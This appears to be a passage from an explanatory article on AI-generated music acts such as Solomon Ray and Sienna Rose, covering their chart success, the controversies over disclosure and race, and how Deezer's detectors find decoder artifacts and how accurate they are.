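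The human Solomon Ray objected that people put "zero" of their heart into a song that AI generates for them, while "God wants costly worship". He has worked as a producer and session musician, and he recognised the other Ray as AI at once, from something in the high end of the vocals and from musical choices so precise that they didn't seem to be a person's. It also saddened him to see listeners "get hoodwinked".

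"Zero" understates the work behind "Find Your Rest", since Townsend evidently spent hours rewriting and regenerating it. The criticism fits the Christmas EP better, since he made all of it in about a day. But demanding sacrifice in worship can exclude people with little time or money. Baptist News Global quoted a homeschooling mother who had set dozens of Bible passages to music for her children. She had no time to record them properly and called AI a gift. Without it, she probably wouldn't have recorded them at all. Ray's account posted a song with a similar defence, about a gift that "was always in me" and a band the singer couldn't afford.

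Saint-Ulysse (2026) responded to this in March in *Listening to AI Worship Music Makes Me Jealous*, after listening to Ray on and off for several weeks. He argued that AI promises a world without limitations, but humans were created with limits for a reason. On that view, lacking a band or a good voice isn't simply an obstacle for software to remove.

Some critics cared more about how people make music together. Kelsey Kramer McGinnis, Christianity Today's worship correspondent, said that musicians gain something from playing together even when they have nothing to sell. The magazine also quoted Todd Korpi, whose book *AI Goes to Church* warns that the technology may strengthen a preference for convenient, "disembodied interaction". In October, Rashid (2026) took up that theme in *Can we worship God using artificial intelligence?* and argued that AI worship music feeds theologies that already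 neglect the body. He had not listened to Ray and didn't plan to, but his objection does not depend on how the songs sound.

The radio host Rick Burgess, in contrast, had heard them and admitted that "they're good songs". He told his audience in January that they still seemed wrong to him because Ray had no soul or spirit and the pictures were no more real than an animation.

Many Christian musicians took a middle position, that AI may help people but should not replace them. The worship singer Phil Wickham said so under Frank's video. The singer Colton Dixon was undecided and thought AI could either speed up tedious work or become a crutch for people who should be seeking inspiration from God. In The Christian Post's *Natalie Grant warns Church on use of AI to shape spirituality* (2026), the singer Natalie Grant called AI "a beautiful tool" but thought it dangerous when a couple of prompts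 could produce something that shapes a listener's faith. She expected AI to make people want live performance more.

Two projects from the autumn of 2026 show how hard it is to say where AI assistance ends. Kid Rock used Suno for choir and orchestral passages on his Christian album *Halfway 2 Jesus* but stressed that it had not written the songs, according to IBTimes UK's *Kid Rock Says He Used AI on Upcoming Album 'Halfway 2 Jesus'* (2026). The Citizen's *AI Turns the Bible into 30,000 Songs* (2026) described a collection that sets scripture in styles from country to hip-hop without changing a word. Grant's worry about prompts that shape belief has less force there, because the words come from the Bible, but Frank's objection that the voice has no spirit would still apply in full.

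### Solomon Ray in 2026

Judging by the published figures, Ray's audience peaked around the end of 2025. He had over 324,000 monthly Spotify listeners on 21 November, over 500,000 when Nightingale wrote a few days later, and over 700,000 by 27 December, according to Pollok. By late February the count had fallen to 499,000, according to RealClearReligion's *Here AI Am to Worship?* (2026). The end of the Christmas season probably explains part of this drop of nearly 30% in two months, since one of Ray's three EPs was Christmas music.

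His Instagram following grew from 48,000 in mid-November to 210,000 by the time of an undated article from The Methodist Church in Singapore, *Solomon Ray and using AI in worship*. This growth is weak evidence of how many people still listened, because following an account takes little effort and people rarely undo it.

The songs kept selling for some months. "Come to Me" was No. 1 on the gospel download chart dated 27 December and reached No. 12 on Hot Gospel Songs a week later. By late March, "Jesus and My Coffee" had become the fourth of Ray's songs to lead the download chart and had climbed to No. 14 on Hot Gospel Songs.

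None of them matched the first hit, however. *Faithful Soul, Pt. II*, released on 16 January, peaked at No. 22 on Top Gospel Albums, while the first *Faithful Soul* had reached No. 10. A later single, "Seated", did not appear on either gospel song chart.

Billboard ranked "Find Your Rest" 22nd on its year-end Hot Gospel Songs chart for 2026. Its chart year begins in the autumn, so the song's best weeks, in November 2025, counted towards that ranking. Because a year-end ranking adds up results over many weeks, the song probably also stayed on the weekly chart well after the argument about it died down.

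## September 2025 to January 2026: Sienna Rose on Spotify's Viral 50

Nobody has publicly admitted to making Sienna Rose, so most of what is known about the act comes from release dates, cover art and the recordings. The songs are slow neo-soul, with a smooth female voice over jazzy guitar and gentle drums. Listeners compared them to Norah Jones, Alicia Keys and especially the British singer Olivia Dean.

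### Forty-five tracks and three faces

Sienna Rose's first songs came out in September 2025. According to The Star's *Is your new favourite singer AI?* (2026), the BBC found that Rose uploaded at least 45 tracks between 28 September and 5 December, or about two every three days.

Other counts vary widely. Consequence's *An AI Artist Has Three Songs in Spotify Viral 50* gives ten albums between September and December, while *Is pop star Sienna Rose really a singer?* (Morris, 2026) gives two albums and two EPs totalling 32 songs. Deletions probably explain the gap. Consequence reports that whoever ran the account removed older albums from Spotify, though they stayed on other services such as Tidal, so a later count of the albums on Spotify would have missed them.

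The deleted albums showed a different singer. In early September Rose was pictured as a pale redhead with an acoustic guitar, and later as a brunette. She only found a large audience as a Black woman singing R&B. Eastern Eye's *Is Sienna Rose, the popular singer with no public face* reported folk and ambient albums under the same name on Tidal, each with a different singer on the cover. It seems unlikely that these albums came from unrelated artists, because several singers called Sienna Rose would have had to start releasing music in the same few months. Streaming services do sometimes put artists with the same name on one page, though, and correcting that mistake would also make albums disappear from Spotify.

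Morris says the maker switched to pictures of a Black woman because the white singer wasn't attracting enough listeners. Headphonesty's *A Breakout Pop Artist Went Viral With 2.7 Million Fans* (2026) gives the same explanation. The maker has never confirmed it, and the white singer had little time to fail. "Into the Blue", the most popular of the soul songs, came out in September, the same month the red-haired white singer appeared. The maker may have tried several characters at nearly the same time and kept the one that caught on.

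Reports that Rose debuted in 2024 are probably wrong. VOI's *The Mystery of Sienna Rose* dates her first single, "Light on My Skin", to 9 February 2024, and The Star also gives 2024. But every other release that VOI lists is from September 2025 or later, and the singer's biography, reproduced in Music of Our Desire's *Sienna Rose*, names a different record, *Velvet Embrace*, as her debut. Musicians can usually enter an earlier release date when they submit a song, so a 2024 date on a Spotify page doesn't prove that the song was available then. The Star also says Rose had faced accusations of being AI since 2024, but it gives no example, and Stereogum traces the speculation back only to 2025.

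### The Viral 50 and the Golden Globes

In mid-January 2026, "Into the Blue", "Safe With You" and "Where Your Warmth Begins" were all on Spotify's Viral 50 – USA. Stereogum named the songs and the list, and Headphonesty published a screenshot of the list. Many other reports didn't say which country's list it was. A post by the South African outlet Newsroom ZA, reproduced in iMusician's *Sienna Rose and the Growing Conversation Around AI Artists*, said two songs were also on the global list.

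Rose does not appear to have topped either list. International Business Times UK's *Is Sienna Rose an AI Singer?* said she had topped the Viral 50 three times, but this looks like a misreading of the fact that she had three songs on it. TechRadar's *We think it’s vitally important to be transparent with listeners* said only "nearly topping", and neither article gave a chart position.

The A.V. Club's *The hottest neo-soul artist on Spotify doesn’t exist* made a different mistake by placing the songs in the "Spotify top 50", which ranks songs by total plays. "Into the Blue" had just over five million plays by 17 January, an average of roughly 45,000 a day since its release. That is a lot for an unknown singer, but far too low for the song to be among the most played in the United States.

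On 12 January, the singer and actress Selena Gomez posted pictures from the Golden Globes on Instagram, set to "Where Your Warmth Begins". The post had 1.3 million likes two days later, according to The A.V. Club. Gomez or someone on her team removed the song that week, as questions about Rose spread.

Gomez's Instagram post made Rose much better known, but it probably didn't put the three songs on the chart. Gomez had used only one of them, and an X user was already pointing out all three on 13 January, in a post Stereogum reproduces. By the next day Rose had 2.7 million monthly listeners, more than a two-day-old post could easily explain.

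Spotify's recommendations are a more likely source of the early audience. The Star quotes a TikTok user called Destiny, who listened to Olivia Dean all the time and noticed that AI artists came on whenever her playlists ended. LaineyGossip reports similar complaints from Norah Jones listeners. The Velvet Sundown had reached many of its listeners in much the same way, by resembling music they already liked. People who hear a song this way haven't searched for the singer and may never look at the name.

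Spotify told the BBC that it does not promote or penalise tracks made with AI tools, and that it isn't always possible to "draw a simple line between AI and non-AI music". If Spotify's software recommends whatever people keep playing, an AI song can spread without special promotion. iMusician thinks bots probably supplied some of the early plays, but offers no direct evidence.

### How suspicion became news

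Rolling Stone reported on 14 January that listeners who thought Rose was AI-generated were probably right, and the BBC reached the same conclusion three days later. People had been raising the possibility since 2025, contrary to a Headphonesty headline that said Rose went viral before "anyone" realised she had never existed. The news reports brought those suspicions to a much larger audience and added evidence from Deezer, whose detector looks for traces that song generators leave in the audio.

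Reports differ on how much of Rose's catalogue Deezer had tagged. Stereogum found a warning on only one album, although Deezer had told Rolling Stone that its system had flagged many albums and songs. Deezer then told TechRadar that it had tagged "the majority" of Rose's albums, but TechRadar reported that all the music was AI-generated. Headphonesty later found warnings on all the albums, so Deezer may have added tags during January.

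A Deezer warning on an album means that some of its tracks are AI-generated, but not necessarily all of them. Deezer's tags are still the strongest single piece of evidence about the recordings, and no singer has come forward to dispute them.

Rose's Spotify page gave no hint of this. The biography called her voice "tender, expressive, and deeply emotional" and said that every note she sang carried "a sense of truth and beauty". VOI notes that the page also had Spotify's blue check, as Solomon Ray's did. "I just listened to her and I am heartbroken," one TikTok user wrote after hearing that Rose might be AI.

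### The clues that listeners used

Most of the people who worked out that Rose was probably AI-generated had no detection software. They relied on clues like these:

| Clue | How people could notice it | Could a shy human artist show it too? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 45 tracks in ten weeks | Checking release dates | Yes, with a large stock of unreleased songs, but this is rare |
| No concerts or interviews | Searching online | Yes |
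| Glossy, nearly identical headshots | Looking at the profile | Yes, after heavy retouching |
| Portraits of different women | Comparing covers on several services | Hardly |
| A faint hiss | Listening | Yes, from old equipment or as a deliberate effect |
| Odd drum patterns | Listening | Yes, from programmed drums or poor editing |
| Plain lyrics | Listening | Yes |

The audible clues are the least reliable. The Star and TechRadar say listeners found the drumbeats inconsistent, while Headphonesty says they looped with mechanical precision. Each could be true of some songs, but people who already suspect a recording can fault a beat for being too regular or too irregular. Bland lyrics are also weak evidence, because they are common in songs written by people.

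The hiss seems to be a more specific sign of AI. Eastern Eye says it runs through "Under the Rain" and "Breathe Again", and attributes it to AI generators that start from static and gradually shape it into music. But Rose's biography cites the "analog textures of 1960s soul" as an inspiration, and tape recordings from that decade hiss. A human producer who wanted an old-fashioned sound might add the noise on purpose.

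Several articles also confuse this hiss with the traces that Deezer's software finds. Gabriel Meseguer-Brocal, a senior research scientist at Deezer, told the BBC that the errors its detector uses are "not perceptual", meaning that people can't hear them. A song without any hiss could therefore still be AI-generated.

The broadcaster Gemma Cairney wondered on BBC radio whether some of the soul was missing. LaineyGossip connects her remark to how closely Rose's voice sticks to the melody, whereas soul singers usually improvise more freely towards the end of a song. But plenty of human singers are just as restrained, including Norah Jones, and listeners often compared Rose to her.

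Online searches turned up better evidence, though much of it could also fit a human artist. Eastern Eye suggested that Rose might be avoiding attention, using a pseudonym or caught in a contract dispute. The British soul group Sault is both secretive and prolific. Its members rarely speak to the press, and it released five albums on a single day in November 2022. However, known musicians are credited on Sault's records, and the group has since played live.

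A Reddit user quoted by International Business Times UK found that the artists Spotify listed beside Rose were mostly AI R&B acts from 2025. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Spotify bases such lists largely on shared listeners, so a human singer could appear among AI acts if the same people heard both.

The portraits are harder to explain innocently. A shy singer might hide behind a retouched or even AI-generated picture, but would have little reason to appear as three different women within a few months. Once the older albums were gone from Spotify, few listeners there could have noticed the changing portraits, because they had to know that another service still had the albums.

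### "I feel real"

The Instagram page with the headshots was offline by about the time of the BBC report. Accounts in Rose's name then began posting videos on TikTok and Instagram. In one, the woman on screen responds to the rumours with "I feel real". Other posts included a supposed childhood photo and captions about performing and perhaps touring in 2026. iMusician reports that users accused the Instagram account of deleting comments that called Rose AI.

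In Rose's videos, iMusician noticed a painting that changed on the wall, nonsensical writing on a dress and a mouth that opened without forming the words of the song. TechRadar pointed to a clip from a podcast that had no name and a host whose eyes wandered. It also found it suspicious that Rose had only 3,867 TikTok followers but 3.6 million monthly listeners on Spotify. This proves little, because the TikTok account had only recently started posting regularly and people who hear a song in a playlist often don't follow the singer anywhere.

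Several TikTok users claimed that the videos used footage of real women, with Rose's face and body placed over theirs. One said they had found the original woman. iMusician treats these claims as unverified. If they are true, a real person made the movements on screen, but that person may have had no part in the music.

It is also unclear who ran these accounts, which were not verified. The maker of the songs may well have posted the denials, but an impostor could have too. In the Velvet Sundown affair, a stranger had fooled reporters by claiming to speak for an AI act. Someone was still posting in March, when Morris described a video asking viewers to watch it twice to help "my little song" go viral.

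### What is known about the maker

Rolling Stone linked several of Rose's songs to Broke, an American independent label, according to Headphonesty. Broke also represents the dance act Haven, whose song "I Run" went viral in late 2025. Jorja Smith's record company, FAMM, accused Haven of leading the public to believe that an AI-generated vocal was Smith's. The song was taken down, and a new version with a human singer later reached the UK top ten.

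Broke's connection to Haven makes it more plausible that the label would handle an AI act, but doesn't establish that it made Rose, since a label can acquire or market a song that someone else produced. Eastern Eye noted that Rose wasn't on Broke's website. A second label, Nostalgic Records, listed her as "London-based". The BBC contacted both labels, and neither had explained who she was by the time of its report.

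Another possible lead is Let Babylon Burn, a credited collaborator on the one album where Stereogum found Deezer's warning. The act's Spotify profile describes a Norwegian artist with self-written lyrics and "AI-enhanced creativity", whereas Rose did not mention AI on Spotify. The profile does not indicate whether this artist had any part in Rose's other songs.

Nobody has publicly established whether one person or a company created Rose, which generator made the songs, or who wrote the lyrics. LaineyGossip suggests that the attacks on Telisha Jones may have persuaded the maker to keep quiet. The timing would fit, since musicians were already criticising Jones's record deal in September. Secrecy also has a commercial use, because a listener who likes a song is less likely to skip it if the page doesn't label it as AI-generated.

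The act was probably profitable. Eastern Eye reported estimated royalties of £2,000 a week, and there was no singer or band to pay. The estimate is plausible for a catalogue with three songs going viral at once, but the labels have not confirmed it.

### From nearly four million listeners to 438,000

Rose's audience grew at first, although Consequence had predicted that it would shrink as more people learned she was AI. Her monthly listeners increased from 2.7 million on 14 January to 3.1 million by 18 January, and LaineyGossip later put the figure at nearly four million. "Into the Blue" had passed 12 million plays by 6 March, so it got more plays in the seven weeks after the BBC report than in the three or four months before it.

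By September 2026, though, Rose's monthly listeners had fallen to about 438,000 (RouteNote, 2026), about 85% below the three million of mid-January and nearly 90% below the peak.

Some people certainly stopped listening because they didn't want AI music, but the fall doesn't show that most did. One commenter in International Business Times UK called Rose "another AI artist to block". The January figure also included people who had played a song once out of curiosity about the argument, and anyone who didn't listen again dropped out of the count after 28 days. Solomon Ray lost nearly 30% of his monthly listeners in two months, although his maker's identity had been public since November, so an AI act can lose much of its audience without a new revelation.

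Changes at Spotify may have contributed to Rose's loss of listeners. It closed the viral charts in May 2026, which removed one place where new listeners could find her, although her songs may already have dropped off by then. Its software might also have recommended them less often as newer songs came out. If iMusician was right, some of the lost listeners were bots. Nobody can tell how much each of these mattered without Spotify's data.

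### The argument over race

The change of portraits led to the most serious accusation against Rose's maker, that a person or company had adopted a Black identity to sell songs. Morris found it "very telling" that the portrait of a redhead had come first. Morris argued that soul and R&B grew out of African American communities facing oppression, and found it maddening to see software turn them into code.

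Critics had made this charge against a virtual performer before. In August 2022, Capitol Records signed FN Meka, a computer-animated character that the label billed as an AI rapper, and dropped the act within days. The advocacy group Industry Blackout had called the character "an amalgamation of gross stereotypes", and Fortune (2022) reported that other critics called it digital blackface.

Mia Moody-Ramirez, a Baylor University journalism professor who is writing a book on digital blackface, told Axios that it occurs when non-Black users exploit Black people online, often through stereotypes. The term refers to the blackface minstrel shows of the nineteenth century, in which white performers darkened their skin to play Black characters. Enongo Lumumba-Kasongo, a scholar who raps as Sammus, said on Science Friday that these shows expressed white fascination as well as mockery. She saw a risk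 that AI voice tools such as Uberduck would continue the practice by letting people take on a Black voice.

Nobody knows the maker's race, so it is unclear whether Rose fits Moody-Ramirez's definition. If a Black woman made the songs, the term would not apply in that sense. But part of the criticism applies whoever the maker was. The covers suggest that someone tried a white folk singer and a Black soul singer under the same name and kept the more successful one. Whoever did that treated race as a marketing choice and let listeners think they were supporting a new Black singer when no such person existed.

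Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026) summarises an investigation that found over 100 social media accounts, run from 34 countries, posting sexual AI-generated images of Black women. Rose's pictures were not sexual, and nothing connects the act to those accounts, but the accounts show that people in many places were already using invented Black women to draw an audience.

Black musicians had also complained about Xania Monet, whose maker is a Black woman. When news of Monet's record deal spread in September 2025, the singer SZA asked "why devalue our music" and suspected that "they wouldn't do this w another genre", according to McCall Online (2025). Rap-Up reports that the R&B singer Muni Long and others complained of the same double standard. AI acts soon succeeded in another genre too, with Breaking Rust and Cain Walker high on the country download chart by November. But Blanco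 Brown heard his own voice in the country hit, which was presented with a picture of a white man, so the success of AI country music did little to answer the complaint that others were profiting from Black musicians' work.

Supporters of Monet replied that AI could give overlooked songwriters like Telisha Jones a platform. An earlier LaineyGossip article reported that some people were excited to see a Black woman succeed with the technology, while others were uneasy that a Black woman was the face of it. The supporters' argument is fairly strong for Jones, who wrote lyrics from her own life and put her name to them. It doesn't yet apply to Rose, because no overlooked songwriter has come forward.

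The critics' argument is harder to apply to Townsend, a Black man from Mississippi who used AI to create a Black gospel singer from Mississippi. This isn't digital blackface by Moody-Ramirez's definition. Morris mentions Solomon Ray in the same passage as Rose but doesn't say that Ray's creator is Black, which weakens the comparison.

Other parts of the complaint still apply to Townsend. Moody-Ramirez also told Axios that AI music is another way to appropriate and commodify Black people for money. A Black user of Suno still pays a company that trained its models on other people's recordings. If those included recordings by Black gospel singers, Townsend's race does not mean that the singers consented or were paid. A gospel singer who loses sales to Ray loses just as much no matter who made the songs.

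Townsend told Axios that he wanted "to add to the richness of gospel music, not subtract from its legacy", and that the genre belongs to everyone who approaches it with respect and sincerity. This defense is broader than he needed, since it would also cover a white maker who loved gospel. He could have relied on his own background. According to the San Antonio Observer, he also argued that a song's authenticity depends on how it moves people, not on who created it. By that test, Rose's songs would also be authentic if they moved people.

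### Sienna Rose and Solomon Ray compared

Rose's uploads began at least three weeks before Townsend released "Find Your Rest", so her act could not have started as a copy of Ray, even though he had chart success first.

| | Sienna Rose | Solomon Ray |
|---|---|---|
| First known songs | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Maker | Unknown | Christopher Jermaine Townsend |
| Disclosure | None on Spotify; unverified accounts insisted that she was real | On Facebook and Instagram, but not in the Spotify biography |
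| Main chart success | Three songs on Viral 50 – USA | No. 1 on Billboard's gospel download chart |
| Highest reported monthly listeners | Nearly 4 million | Over 700,000 |
| How the truth came out | Listeners' suspicions, press reports and Deezer's detector, with no confession | Ray's own social media pages, then Forrest Frank's warning and Townsend's video |

The two charts also differ in how far they reflect listeners' own choices. Buyers chose "Find Your Rest", but Spotify probably played "Into the Blue" to many people who had not asked for it.

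## How software identifies AI-generated recordings

Deezer said in January 2026 that it had flagged many of Sienna Rose's albums and songs as computer-generated, according to the BBC's *The mysterious singer with millions of streams* (2026). Deezer scientist Gabriel Meseguer-Brocal said that the generators make inaudible errors, which are easy to spot with "a few mathematical operations" and form a "unique signature" of the software used.

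Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues at Deezer published two papers in 2025 that explain the operations. *AI-Music Detection*, the code page by Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, describes the later method as a component that led to Deezer's commercial detector. The papers therefore explain the principle behind Rose's flags, though the commercial system may well use other evidence.

### How a decoder leaves regular peaks

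Many generators compose in compressed codes that may have only 150 time steps per second, while the finished sound has 48,000 values per second. The decoder reaches that rate through several stages of upsampling, each of which multiplies the number of values.

To turn each value into four, a common kind of upsampling layer inserts three zeros after each value, then runs a short filter over the result to fill the gaps. The filter is a few numbers that the model learned in training. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025) proved in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* that the inserted zeros leave a regular pattern in the spectrum, which shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency.

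If the last layer of a decoder upsamples fourfold and produces 48,000 values per second (48 kHz), its input has 12,000 per second. If that input were a constant 1, 1, 1, the inserted zeros would turn it into 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, a pulse repeating 12,000 times a second. A constant has energy only at 0 Hz, but the pulse also has energy at 12 kHz and its multiples. A 48 kHz recording can't contain frequencies above 24 kHz, so the new peaks are at 12 and 24 kHz.

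The input in a real decoder varies, but it usually also has a constant part, because the network's layers add fixed numbers and often cut off negative values. The zeros copy the whole spectrum, including the peak from that constant part, to every multiple of 12 kHz. In general, a layer that multiplies an input rate *f* by *k* leaves peaks at 0, *f*, 2*f* and so on, for a total of *k*/2 + 1 peaks, with *k*/2 rounded down.

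The filter could in principle remove the copies. If it repeated each value four times, the pulse would become a constant again and the peak at 12 kHz would disappear. But a filter with only three to seven numbers, trained to do other things, is unlikely to cancel every peak.

Earlier layers add peaks that are closer together. If the second-to-last layer upsampled fivefold, from 2.4 to 12 kHz, it would leave peaks at 2.4 and 4.8 kHz, and the last layer would copy those too. The final sound would then have a peak every 2.4 kHz, or 11 in all. Encodec, an open-source audio compressor that the generator MusicGen uses, has four such layers, which upsample by 8, 5, 4 and 2. Together they multiply the sampling rate by 320 and leave 161 peaks, one every 150 Hz in a 48 kHz recording.

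The peaks are small, and music normally hides them. Stronger peaks can sound like a hiss, so the hiss that listeners noticed in some of Rose's songs may have come from the same process.

Training doesn't move the peaks, because their positions depend only on the decoder's design. The researchers trained a compressor called DAC four times, using three music collections and, for one of them, two random starting points. The peaks were in the same places every time. This supports Meseguer-Brocal's remark about a signature, but the signature belongs to a decoder design, so two programs that share a design could leave the same peaks, and a company can change its design between versions.

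### Training a detector

If most of the human songs in its training data are classical and most of the AI songs are pop, a detector may score well simply by recognising classical music. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, avoided this problem by making artificial copies of human recordings. They ran 25,000 tracks from the Free Music Archive (FMA), an open collection, through nine versions of four compression systems. The copies had the same tunes, performers and file quality as the originals, so a detector could distinguish them only by the traces the decoder left.

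A small neural network distinguished originals from copies with 99.8% accuracy when given 0.8 seconds of sound at a time. It also correctly identified 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from songs that MusicGen created from text prompts, although it had not trained on any complete generated songs.

The program in the second paper is much simpler. It averages the spectrum over the whole track, which blurs the changing notes into a smooth slope but leaves the peaks in place. It then subtracts the slope and keeps a band of frequencies, typically 5 to 16 kHz. A logistic regression multiplies the height at each frequency by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the track is AI-generated.

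The researchers tested this program on human tracks from FMA and on AI songs from SONICS, a collection of about 50,000 songs by Suno and Udio. It correctly classified 99.97% of the human tracks and all the songs from the two generator versions it had trained on. It also detected at least 99.9% of songs from two older versions of Suno it had not trained on. But it detected only 39.83% of songs from a version of Udio it had not trained on, perhaps because Udio had changed its decoder. A much larger neural network detected 96% of songs from that version, so those songs evidently contained other signs of AI generation.

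### Accuracy on unfamiliar music

Deezer claims even better results for its commercial detector. The FAQ in Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports 99.8% accuracy, with the detector missing about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flagging fewer than 1 in 10,000 human tracks. The FAQ does not describe the test songs, and figures like these depend heavily on which songs are tested.

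Other researchers have tested Deezer's published method on their own collections. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 detectors on 361,166 tracks, including AI songs from ten generators. *ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) compared four detectors on 579 tracks. Oh had developed the detector that ranked first, so it is useful to have both studies. The table shows their results for Deezer's method.

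| Test music | Study | AI tracks missed | Human tracks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten generators included in training | Liu and colleagues | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Suno, when left out of training | Liu and colleagues | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Udio, when left out of training | Liu and colleagues | 61.3% | 2.2% |
| AI songs with altered pitch and speed | Liu and colleagues | 93.6% | Not tested |
| Human music uploaded before 2010 | Liu and colleagues | None included | 5.6% |
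| Suno songs | Oh | 3.2% | None included |
| Songs from a mixed set of generators | Oh | 66.8% | None included |
| Human songs from FMA | Oh | None included | 2.0% |
| Human songs from the web, chosen as hard cases | Oh | None included | 21.1% |

The method works well on Suno, which made Solomon Ray's and Xania Monet's songs, but poorly on some other generators. Afchar and colleagues identified the reason in their first paper. When they trained a detector on one family of decoders and tested it on another, it usually caught almost none of the AI tracks, because it had learned to detect particular traces and classified any track without them as human. The lack of a flag is therefore weak evidence that a person made a recording, especially if the recording could have come from a new or obscure generator.

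Deezer had acknowledged by August 2025 that its tool could detect only songs from certain generators (GBH, 2025). It has since said that it has a more general approach that doesn't always need examples from each generator. *MusicDET* (2026) describes a detector that learns what human music is like and flags recordings that don't fit. The detector performed well on kinds of music it had not trained on, but it might also flag an unusual human recording.

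Altered audio is harder to identify because the peaks move. If someone speeds up a song by 10%, as people often do for TikTok videos, a peak at 12 kHz moves to 13.2 kHz, where the detector may miss it. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) present a solution for speed changes in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*. Their program slides the expected pattern of peaks along a logarithmic frequency scale until it fits. This works because a change of speed shifts all the peaks by the same distance on that scale.

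On Suno songs at altered speeds, their detector scored 0.986 on F1, a measure that combines the share of AI tracks a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct (1 is perfect). The older method scored 0.675, even after training on altered songs. The new detector still needs retraining for each generator, and other alterations can make it fail. Some uploaders will try to evade detection, and Afchar and colleagues expect detectors to need regular updates, as antivirus software does.

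Even harmless processing can change a detector's verdict. In *The AI music arms race*, Cros Vila, Sturm and colleagues (2025) studied 10,000 human and 20,000 AI-generated tracks. According to a summary by Dugelay and colleagues, a routine file conversion changed the verdict on many of the AI tracks.

The table's worrying figure for human musicians is the 21.1% of difficult human songs wrongly flagged as AI-generated. Oh had collected only 73 of these songs, so the estimate is rough, but it's about ten times the rate for the FMA songs. Other detectors had the same problem more severely. In Liu and colleagues' study, one neural network made almost no errors in the main test but wrongly flagged nearly 72% of the human tracks from before 2010. Deezer's method did best on that older music.

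Moroşanu, Cecan and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task*, looked at one likely source of such errors. They collected songs from YouTube in both AI versions and edited human versions, including remixes and slowed-down copies. Their detector mistook 28% of the ten-second clips of edited human music for AI. It did better when it combined the clips from a whole video, reaching a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on AI and edited human music) of 81.1%.

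Liu and colleagues also used ten-second clips in their main tests, which may have worsened the results for Deezer's method because it was designed to average over a whole track. Deezer receives clean, complete files from distributors, which are easier to judge than music on television. Lopez-Ayala, Cabello and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Music Detection in Broadcast Monitoring*, found that F1 scores fell below 0.6 when the music was short or played behind speech. *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (2026) reports a further decline on real television recordings, even for a detector trained for broadcasts.

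### False flags among 170,000 uploads a day

Even a low error rate produces many mistakes on a service that receives this much music. Deezer's figures for fully AI-generated uploads have risen quickly:

| Date | AI tracks per day | Share of uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 10,000 | About 10% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | Nearly 75,000 | 44% |
| June and July 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% at the June peak |

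The January 2026 figures come from Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*, and the others come from Deezer. In July, Belfiore (2026) reported in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* that AI tracks had passed half of daily uploads for the first time. Wendel (2026) reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that the detector had found more than 42 million AI tracks by October. These counts exclude AI songs the detector misses, so the true numbers may be higher.

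The first three rows imply that Deezer received between 90,000 and 96,000 non-AI tracks a day throughout that period, so AI music accounts for nearly all the growth in uploads.

In April 2026, 75,000 AI tracks a day made up 44% of uploads, which implies a total of about 170,000 a day, with about 95,000 not flagged as AI. If nearly all of those 95,000 were human recordings, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 human track in 1,000 would make about 95 such mistakes a day, or roughly 35,000 a year. There would be fewer than 10 a day at the false-positive rate Deezer claims, and about 1,900 at the 2% that Liu and colleagues measured for the published method.

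Even with 95 mistakes a day, only about one flag in 800 would be wrong, because so many of the uploads are AI-generated. In a collection where only 1% of 100,000 tracks were AI-generated, the same detector would catch nearly all 1,000 but also flag 99 human tracks, so about one flag in 11 would be wrong. A flag on a song uploaded in late 2025, like Rose's, is therefore more credible than a flag on an album from 1995.

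Musicians can lose listeners if their tracks are wrongly flagged, because Deezer removes flagged tracks from its recommendations and editorial playlists. Billboard also uses Deezer's detection tool to help determine which songs on its charts are AI-generated. Dugelay and colleagues recommend that a person review the evidence before a service acts on it. Their detector would help the reviewer because it shows which pattern it matched and how far it had to shift that pattern.

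Errors also add up across a listener's playlists. In June 2026, Deezer launched a free tool that scans playlists from about 20 streaming services. Terroy (2026) reported in *Deezer launches free AI music detector for users of major streaming platforms* that 43% of users who switched to Deezer already had AI music in their playlists. By November, the figure was 57% of people, according to Deezer data in Wendel (2026), *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*. A listener whose 1,000 saved songs were all made by humans would have about a 10% chance of at least one false flag at an error rate of 1 in 10,000, but a 63% chance at 1 in 1,000. The 57% figure is therefore convincing only if Deezer's error rate is about as low as the company claims.

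### Many flags on one artist

Rose had at least 45 tracks. If a detector wrongly flags 1 human track in 1,000 and its errors are independent, a human singer with 45 tracks has about a 4% chance of at least one false flag. On a large service, many singers would get one. The chance of two or more is about 0.1%, and ten or more would be practically impossible.

Flags on different songs by the same singer are probably not fully independent. A singer who records every song with the same equipment and effects may cause the same detection error each time, and Oh's results show that some kinds of human recordings get many more false flags than others. Flags on many songs are still much stronger evidence than a flag on one, particularly if the songs differ in style and production. In Rose's case, the flags also agree with other clues, such as the changing portraits and the pace of the releases.

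A single AI-generated track is enough for Deezer to tag an album, so the number of tagged albums doesn't show how many songs were flagged. Deezer told the BBC that it had flagged many songs and albums, which is better evidence than the album tags alone, but the BBC report gives no count or scores for individual songs.

### Why a flag does not identify the songwriter

The decoder creates the peaks at the last step, when it builds the waveform. By then the words and melody already exist, and the decoder works the same way whether a person or a chatbot wrote the lyrics. Telisha Jones's songs about her own life can therefore get the same flag as songs made from a one-line prompt. A flag also doesn't show who runs an artist's account. If Meseguer-Brocal is right about the signature, Deezer may know which generator made Rose's songs, but that generator could have millions of users.

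The peaks don't prove that a machine composed the music. Afchar and colleagues trained their first detector on human performances that they had run through a decoder, and it learned to classify those as artificial. Processing a real recording with similar software might therefore produce similar peaks.

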